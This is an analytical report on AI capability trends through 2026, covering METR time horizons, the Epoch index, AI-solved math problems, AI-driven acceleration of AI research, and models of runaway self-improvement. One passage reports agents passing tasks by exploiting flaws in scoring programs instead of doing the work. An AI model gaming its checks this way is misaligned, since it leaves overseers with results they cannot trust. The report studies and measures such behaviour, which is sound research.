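1. The researchers collect tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set they used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours.
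2. Skilled professionals do the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from distorting it. If too few people succeed, an expert estimates the length.
3. An AI agent tries each task about six times, and the researchers record how often it succeeds.
4. They fit a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the logarithm of the task's length, so that every doubling counts as an equal step.
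5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve is *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and β is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Horizons for reliable work are therefore much shorter than the usual 50% figures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success, but only a little over an hour at 80%.

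A 50% success rate is an average, and a model's reliability can vary widely from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

### How fast the horizon doubles

The horizon of the leading models doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. Counting only models released since 2023, it doubled every 131 days, and since 2024, every 89. These are METR's estimates for some of the models:

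| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

People often work out a rate from two models. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2024, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. That is a factor of 180, or about 7.5 doublings, in 23 months. By this calculation the horizon doubled every 94 days, compared with every 131 days when METR fits a line to the leading models since 2023.

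The main reason is that the calculation starts with Opus 3. GPT-4 already had a horizon of 3.5 minutes a year earlier, so this leaves out a year in which the horizon barely changed. Starting with GPT-4 gives a doubling time of 139 days. People choose Opus 4.6 as the endpoint because it set a record, and a record is more likely than an ordinary measurement to include an error in the model's favor. If Opus 4.6's horizon were 5.3 hours, the bottom of its range, the horizon would have doubled every 111 days since Opus 3.

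Estimating the growth rate from only two endpoints can also give the right answer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper, lists a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six years later. That is a doubling every 208 days, close to the fitted trend. A fitted line is safer because no single model affects it much, but someone still has to choose where it starts.

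The fit since 2024 gives growth as fast as the calculation from Opus 3 does, so the horizon did start growing faster around then. Part of the speedup may come from the tasks used to measure it. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Almost three of the 7.5 doublings between Opus 3 and Opus 4.6 fall in the easier range, below 30 minutes.

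This can't be the whole explanation, because growth stayed fast above the easy stretch. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from one hour to 12 hours, doubling about every 97 days.

In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a new set of tasks, some of them much longer. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between METR's earlier estimates of the doubling time since 2023 and since 2024. The horizon is still growing exponentially, but these figures don't show the doubling time getting shorter.

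### How far to trust the readings

The biggest weakness is a shortage of long tasks. Of the 228 tasks, only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those. None takes more than 30 hours. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this set, which is why it needed new tasks. Even the estimate for Opus 4.6 ranges from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model was near the limit of what the test could measure, which makes it hard to tell different levels of ability apart.

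The exact figures also depend on how the researchers analyse the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tries several reasonable alternatives:

- Leaving out the tasks that are publicly available cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.
- Experts' estimates of task length are often wrong by a factor of two or more. The tasks that look longest are probably overestimates, and correcting for this might reduce the horizon by about 30%, although METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.
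- Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success lowers the horizon from 12 hours to nine.

The last result seems backwards, since a model that never failed an easy task would be better than the real one. But occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% further out.

Most of these problems affect the horizons more than the growth rate. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the number of doublings between any two models stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how METR calculates human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that grows with task length would distort the growth rate more. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people,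 the long tasks would look too short, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

Agents also sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR searches for suspicious runs using keywords and language models, and several people then review them and correct the scores. A model's horizon therefore depends partly on what the reviewers count as cheating. Because there are so few long tasks, correcting a handful of runs could change a leading model's result considerably.

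Finally, METR's tasks are more clearly defined than real work, with complete instructions and a clear test of success. The people METR times are also new to the project, so a two-hour task is what a new employee, rather than someone who knows the code well, could do in two hours. METR also found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

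Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) covers a wider range of work than METR's tasks. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a statistical method that examiners also use to compare students who took different exams. The method assigns an ability to each model and a difficulty to each benchmark, then adjusts both until they predict the actual scores as well as possible. Epoch can therefore compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks. When models get nearly everything right on an old benchmark, the index relies on harder ones.

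The disadvantage, as Nguyen and Fithian note, is that ECI isn't tied to anything outside the tests. Someone who has never seen the chart can understand a two-hour horizon, but not a gain of ten ECI points.

The best models' ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, at roughly the same time as growth in METR's time horizon sped up. The two measures use different sets of tasks, so the acceleration is less likely to be a quirk of METR's set. But developers were putting more effort into coding and mathematics at the time, and both measures include many tasks of that kind.

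The evidence for a second acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used an internal version of ECI and found that the company's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR compared this with progress since March 2024 and gave a plausible range for the speed-up of about 1.3 to 3 times. That range includes both modest and dramatic changes.

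In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different trend lines. The points also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. The distinction matters because moving to a larger model helps a company once, while a steeper trend keeps producing gains. METR's assessment gives reasons for rejecting a jump alone, and dprkay's version still includes some acceleration. Readers can't tell from the published graph how much progress accelerated, and Anthropic redacted the other evidence of acceleration, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

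### Open problems in mathematics

The most striking results of 2026 don't appear on either scale. By mid-2025, AI models had matched the best secondary-school students in mathematics. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a set on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the announcement shook the mathematical world.

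By August, AI had helped solve three problems, including the Jacobian conjecture, from five famous lists. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concluded that mathematical discovery had probably sped up, but that the value of AI's contributions was hard to measure.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. A computer has checked a complete proof for 42% of the problems. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

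One result concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The important zeros all lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could exclude them only from a thin, narrowing region along each edge of the strip. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, and Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis six weeks later. Another paper shows that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, the standard approximate methods are extremely hard to improve on even slightly.

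In *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of these results. For example, the new Fourier transform algorithm saves far too few steps to be worth using. But he expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas could put some of them to practical use.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open math problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been solved as of early December. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of the results people had found over the previous decade, so AI was not only good at finding counterexamples.

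At 32 in six months, the pace was 16 times the old record. Steady improvement in AI's ability could produce such a burst, so it doesn't prove that the ability is accelerating. Mathematicians had already solved the famous problems within their reach, so the remaining ones were all at least slightly too hard for them. A model that improved at a constant rate would solve almost none of these for years, and then a great many soon after it passed the level of the best mathematicians.

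The models also failed to solve most of the problems OpenAI gave them. Leech and colleagues estimate that it tried about 4,000, for a success rate of 9%. The successes, however, took an average of around three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, so most of them didn't depend on enormous spending. Whatever its cause, the burst shows that AI can do original work at the highest level in at least one field.

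### What models still get wrong

METR compared its fitted curves with the actual results and noted that models occasionally fail at tasks that should be very easy. Even rare failures matter to someone who needs the right answer every time. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get the same question right five times in a row only 86% of the time.

Models have more trouble when success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Automatic checking has driven much of the progress in mathematics and coding, but it is little help in teaching a model which research direction will seem wise in two years.

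*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap between AI models' performance on tests and in real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how long a task their models can complete in the companies' own work. Naam used the models' ECI scores to estimate the task lengths METR would have found. At an 80% success rate, his estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

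Small differences between tests and real work can produce ratios as extreme as those. Suppose a model succeeds at half of 12-hour test tasks and 80% of one-hour ones, and that 15% of real requests are impossible whatever their length. To succeed at 80% of all real requests, the model has to complete 94% of the possible ones. On METR's curve, it can do that only for tasks of up to five minutes, so the same model has an 80% horizon of an hour on the tests and five minutes on real requests. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his comparison, along with the doubts about using ECI to estimate a horizon.

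His evidence on growth is harder to explain away. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than it would have on METR's trend. A constant share of impossible requests can't explain this, because it would shorten the horizon without slowing its growth. Four months at one company is not much data, but if the pattern continues, METR's chart will be a poor guide to how quickly AI is becoming useful.

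### Straight lines and exponentials

The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale, as it does for the chess program that gains 100 Elo points a year. A third scale gives a different picture again. Suppose the program starts 400 points behind the world champion, which means odds of one to ten:

| Year | Elo points ahead of the champion | Odds of beating the champion | Expected share of the points |
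|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 2 | −200 | 0.32 | 24% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 | 91% |

The share of points rises fastest around year 4 and then levels off, so someone who saw only that column might think the program was reaching a limit.

ECI is like the Elo rating, and an ordinary benchmark score is like the last column. A time horizon is more like the odds, since METR's chart shows each doubling as an equal step. The same progress can therefore be a straight line on ECI and an exponential on METR's chart, so exponential growth doesn't mean runaway growth.

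Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no scale like Celsius, where each extra degree means the same amount of warming. Benchmarks can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. If Lewis is right, even a bend in ECI is not conclusive, because stretching some parts of the scale and shrinking others would straighten the bend without changing the ranking.

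This is a serious problem for any claim that AI is improving twice as fast as before. It doesn't make the claim meaningless, because some comparisons don't depend on the scale. If one model does as well as another, stretching the scale won't change that.

A company could decide the matter by picking a level of performance near the frontier, recording how much training compute it took to reach that level, and then recording how long its researchers took to achieve each successive halving of that amount. It would repeat this at higher levels as its models improved, since some better methods only help in large models. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold improvement since 2019, which is about one halving every nine months.

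If the next halvings took six months, then four, then three, while the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments grew no faster than before, progress would clearly be speeding up. If the time fell to five months and stayed there, AI would have given research a large boost, but not a self-reinforcing one. Companies could publish these times, along with the growth in their research staff and computing power, without revealing how they had made their models more efficient.

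## How much of AI research AI can do

AI research consists of writing code, running experiments towards a set goal, choosing which experiments to run, and choosing which problems to work on. AI already writes most of the code at some leading companies. When a computer can score the results, the best models choose experiments at least as well as experts. They have done much worse when nobody supplies a score, and hardly anyone has tested how well they choose problems.

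### Writing code

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's new code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before it released its coding agent in February 2025. Claude's true share of the lines is probably higher, because Anthropic says its method misses some of Claude's code and the remainder includes code that ordinary software generated automatically. But the figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the work, since engineers still direct Claude and review what it writes.

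Claude also needs less help than it did. In May it completed 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks without correction, up 50 percentage points in six months. That figure is less certain than it looks, because another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded and the mix of tasks changes from month to month. In one case, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the cause in about two hours by testing one setting after another. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days.

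### Why the productivity figures disagree

Estimates of how much AI helps technical staff range from an eightfold gain to a loss. Anthropic supplied the figures for its own staff, and the others come from METR's research.

| Measure | Who and when | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged | Anthropic engineers, spring 2026 against 2024 | 8 times as many |
| Own estimate of output | 130 Anthropic research staff, March 2026 | 4 times as much |
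| Own estimate of speed | 349 technical workers, early 2026 | 3 times as fast |
| Own estimate of value | The same 349 workers | 1.4 to 2 times as much |
| Controlled trial | Open-source developers, late 2025 | 6% faster |
| Controlled trial | 16 open-source developers, early 2025 | 19% slower |

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But nobody had planned to spend four years on those errors, so the fixes were worth much less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's normal work.

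For the same reason, METR (2026) asked its 349 respondents about value as well as speed. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on essential work. With AI, that work takes 30 hours, and the researcher spends the other ten making charts that would have taken 80 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 120 hours, so the researcher is three times as fast. But if the charts are worth only as much as ten hours of the essential work, the value of the week's work has risen by 25%.

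People also misjudge how much time they save. In the early-2025 trial, METR randomly decided which tasks the developers could use AI for. Afterwards the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. METR's staff, who know about this result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR also looked at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

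Anthropic's poll avoided part of the problem by asking staff about projects they would have worked on anyway. Even so, the company thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, wording and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk.

Controlled trials have the opposite bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) gives an overall speed-up of 6%, far below what the developers reported. But many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, according to a METR statement quoted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR (2026) found that some participants left tasks unfinished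 when they couldn't use AI, and that people who did other work while an agent ran struggled to record their time. METR thinks its central estimate is probably a poor guide to AI's real effect on these developers.

The estimates of value are the most relevant evidence for early 2026, but they are self-reported and may be too high. None of these studies covers models from late 2026.

### Running experiments towards a set goal

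Anthropic repeats a test with each new Claude model, giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

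Anthropic warns against expecting a 52-fold speedup in a real training run, because the result depends on how inefficient the original code was. Independent tests on code that people had already spent two years improving produced far smaller gains.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on eight H100s, which are powerful AI chips made by Nvidia. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. In July 2026, METR (2026) used the contest to introduce the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an AI agent:

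1. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a language model estimate how long other people's improvements had taken. Each 1% gain in speed seemed to cost about $2,500 of human labour.
2. It gave six models the record-holding program from March 2026, which trained the model in about 86 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 on improving it.
3. It ran the agents' programs again many times, since training times vary by chance. The apparent gains of the two oldest models disappeared.
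4. It found the budget at which each agent's gain equalled what the same money would have bought from people.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300, the budget above which people were better value than the agent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the ideas from the two best models, but thought most of what the agents tried was routine adjustment of settings. METR estimates people had put in a total of about $250,000 worth of labour, so the agents' contribution was small.

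The dollar figures are rough because they assume that a 1% gain costs people $2,500. If it costs $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The 1.5% speed-up doesn't depend on that assumption. But METR's test harness was inefficient, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test left out several newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

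Running such an agent twice won't necessarily double the gain. If the agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, a second run will mostly find the same ones again or have few left to find. People are slower at first but can keep finding other kinds of improvement.

### Choosing experiments when there is a score

Claude agents outperformed two human researchers in a safety project that Anthropic published in April. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Anthropic measured the gap between the weaker model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week, while the team of agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had set the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale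 models.

Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the session up to that point and asked them to suggest the next step. A separate Claude model, which was shown how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The result for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 51%.

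Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers chose badly, so the 64% does not show that Claude has better judgement than they do. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model that made every choice in the researcher's place would therefore have corrected some mistakes but replaced many good decisions with worse ones. The improvement since November is more informative because it compares both models on the same moments.

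The best independent test is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a set of eight AI research tasks such as selecting training data and training small language models. It separates choosing experiments from coding. The model under test describes an experiment, another agent writes and runs the code, and the model reads the results and decides what to try next. The model can use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent under the same limits, and at least two attempted each task.

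The main measure compares how much chip time the best expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's ratio is 2. Claude Opus 5.5's ratio was 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37, and each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The leading models' ratios had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

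The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be real because the score may rise very little over many hours late in a project. A slightly better researcher can then reach the old score in far less time without achieving a much higher final score. That speedup would greatly benefit a company that is short of chips, but it is weaker evidence that AI will find things people can't.

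Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for novelty and found no component that was new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either. The better models and most of the experts combined known methods, so the tasks may not have required new ones.

The tasks were easier to score than much real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the results of both models they tested fell by half or more. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance. The experts would probably also have done worse without the scoring method.

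### Research without a score

In many research projects, part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test AI on such work, which they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and money for chips to write a paper on each question. A researcher who had worked on the original paper then reviewed Claude's version.

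Both reviewers rejected the papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the first scored 2 and the second 1. The agents had done the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled those of the original researchers. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and quickly gave up on them. In the project on tables, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and, with 110 hours left, never looked for a fundamentally different one. Instead, it argued that the kind of detector it was supposed to design couldn't exist, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". Software reviewers had pointed out many of the flaws that human reviewers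 found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. This probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the agents' own reviewing program never accepted the papers either. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them, including Narayanan and Kapoor, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures.

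Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the models have since improved. On TasteVal, Opus 4.8 scored 0.84, little more than a third of Opus 5.5's score. Nobody has yet published a shadow evaluation of Opus 5.5 or GPT-6, so we don't know whether they also choose better experiments on questions without a score.

### Choosing problems, and whether that is what matters

Even in the shadow evaluations, people supplied the question. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing the choice of problems by having models compare 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that people agree with one another 77% of the time. Nobody carried out the competing projects to see which was more useful, so the test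 shows whether models share researchers' preferences, but not whether those preferences are right.

The obvious objection to Anthropic's figures is that choosing problems is the most important part of research. On this view, a company with excellent AI coders but nobody to direct them would write a lot of software but make little progress. Anthropic says it already has far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue, which makes choosing well more valuable.

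Its reply has three parts. First, as Clark also argues, most progress doesn't depend on rare breakthroughs. Second, even if Claude never develops good judgement, people who leave the other work to it can direct far more research than before. Third, AI may eventually acquire judgement, just as it learned to explain jokes.

The NanoGPT contest suggests that the first part is only partly right. Early on, people sped up the program mainly by borrowing known techniques, at a cost of about $200 per 1% improvement. Once these ran out, more of the improvements were original, and the cost rose to $2,500 per 1%. No single later improvement cut the training time by more than 8%, so progress didn't depend on rare breakthroughs, but it did depend on a steady supply of small new ideas. TasteVal found no such ideas in the models' submissions.

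The second part is stronger because it doesn't require AI to have any judgement. It supports a large boost to research, though not necessarily one that keeps growing. The third is a guess, but the rise in TasteVal scores makes it more plausible. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended and how much consists of improving a known score. If most of it is improving a known score, their agents' failures matter much less.

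### From faster work to better models

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before comes closest to measuring the whole process. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. The estimate from Anthropic's internal index was 1.9 times, but adding other developers' models reduced it to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

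If progress has doubled and AI accounts for four-fifths of the increase, as METR guesses, AI has added about 80% to the earlier rate. That is far less than the fourfold output Anthropic's staff reported. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the staff imagined having no AI at all, whereas AI was already helping during METR's baseline period. But they fit the pattern in the productivity studies, in which people feel they are getting much more done but the measured benefit is smaller.

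### What the companies could publish

Anthropic's public statements are a poor substitute for its data. Its public risk report of August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less definite. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at a doubling due to AI, and Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it.

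Anthropic told METR that it had redacted evidence to avoid helping other AI developers, but companies could publish some of the most useful figures without revealing much about their methods. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, data, computing for experiments, and running AI models that do research. They also want companies to report what share of technical advances AI has produced. For that share to be meaningful, a company would need to record who had each idea as well as who wrote the code, and count failed attempts.

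Better staff surveys would help too. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. It also suggests taking AI away from randomly chosen people for a month to learn what they would pay to keep it. A company that did this to whole teams could also compare how much useful research they finished with and without AI.

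Companies could test agents' research judgement by running shadow evaluations on their own unpublished projects. They complete far more such projects than the two that Kirgis and colleagues could study, and they can use models that outsiders can't. Before a project's results circulated, an agent would get the original question and the same computing budget as the human team. Researchers would then grade both pieces of work without knowing which was the agent's. If agents matched people on most of several dozen projects, the objection about judgement would be much weaker. Companies could also let agents and people choose their own questions, then compare a year later how many of each group's results had gone into a new model.

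## Whether self-improvement would feed on itself

METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast is consistent with either a single large speedup from AI or a process in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. The outcome depends on whether the extra research done by better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas as the easy ones are used up. Economists have long studied these two effects in other industries, and their equations give a fairly precise condition for runaway improvement.

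### When growth depends on its own level

Let *A* stand for how capable or efficient AI is. The simplest model of feedback makes the speed of improvement proportional to a power of *A*:

speed of improvement = *k* × *A*^*r*

The constant *k* sets the pace, and *r* sets the strength of the feedback. Doubling *A* multiplies the speed by 2^*r*, so each doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. In this table, the first doubling always takes 12 months.

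| *r* | Months for the first four doublings | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | Straight line |
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Faster than a straight line, slower than exponential |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Infinite after 41 months |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Infinite after 24 months |

If *r* is above 1, infinitely many doublings happen in a finite time, which is singular growth. Small differences in *r* around 1 eventually have a large effect on how long each doubling takes. The tenth doubling takes 22 months if *r* is 0.9 and just over six months if *r* is 1.1.

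### Harder ideas and more researchers

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of innovation that breaks this feedback into parts:

speed of improvement = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

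With a fixed number of researchers, *r* equals 1 − β. This is below 1 if ideas get any harder to find, so progress slows unless the number of researchers keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Better AI can supply more researchers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord considers a simple case in which AI systems running on a fixed number of chips do all the research. If the systems become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. Putting this into Jones's equation raises the exponent to 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Growth therefore runs away if the extra researchers speed up progress more than the increasing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down.

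Cunningham and colleagues call the ratio λ/β the return to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles, in the long run, when research effort doubles. At a return of exactly 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, and doubling the number of researchers keeps the time per doubling the same.

In this model, the number of AI researchers grows, but they never become more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

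### How strong the loop was in 2026

People still do much of the research, so doubling AI's efficiency doesn't yet double research effort. To allow for this, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop by multiplying three numbers:

1. The return to research, which they put at about 1. Algorithmic efficiency was tripling every year, and so, roughly, were the number of researchers and the supply of chips for experiments.
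2. The extra research effort that comes with each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They found almost no direct evidence about this.
3. The number of ECI points that come with better algorithms. This is about 6.5 points each time efficiency is multiplied by *e* (2.72), or 4.5 points per doubling.

Self-sustaining acceleration requires the product to be above 1, so each ECI point has to add about 15% to research effort (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.154). Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

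The best available estimate is that each additional point raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff thought AI had made them four times as productive. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, or 0.087 for each of the 16 points. Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.56.

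A loop of that strength still helps considerably. Suppose a company stopped adding staff and chips, and doubling research effort doubled the pace of improvement. If one doubling of efficiency took 12 months, the next would take 16 and the one after that 22. Without help from AI, those two doublings would take 24 and 48 months.

All three numbers are uncertain. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects the loop.

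| Change | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold | 0.47 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| AI has doubled research effort instead of quadrupling it | 0.28 |
| AI has multiplied research effort by 12 | 1.01 |

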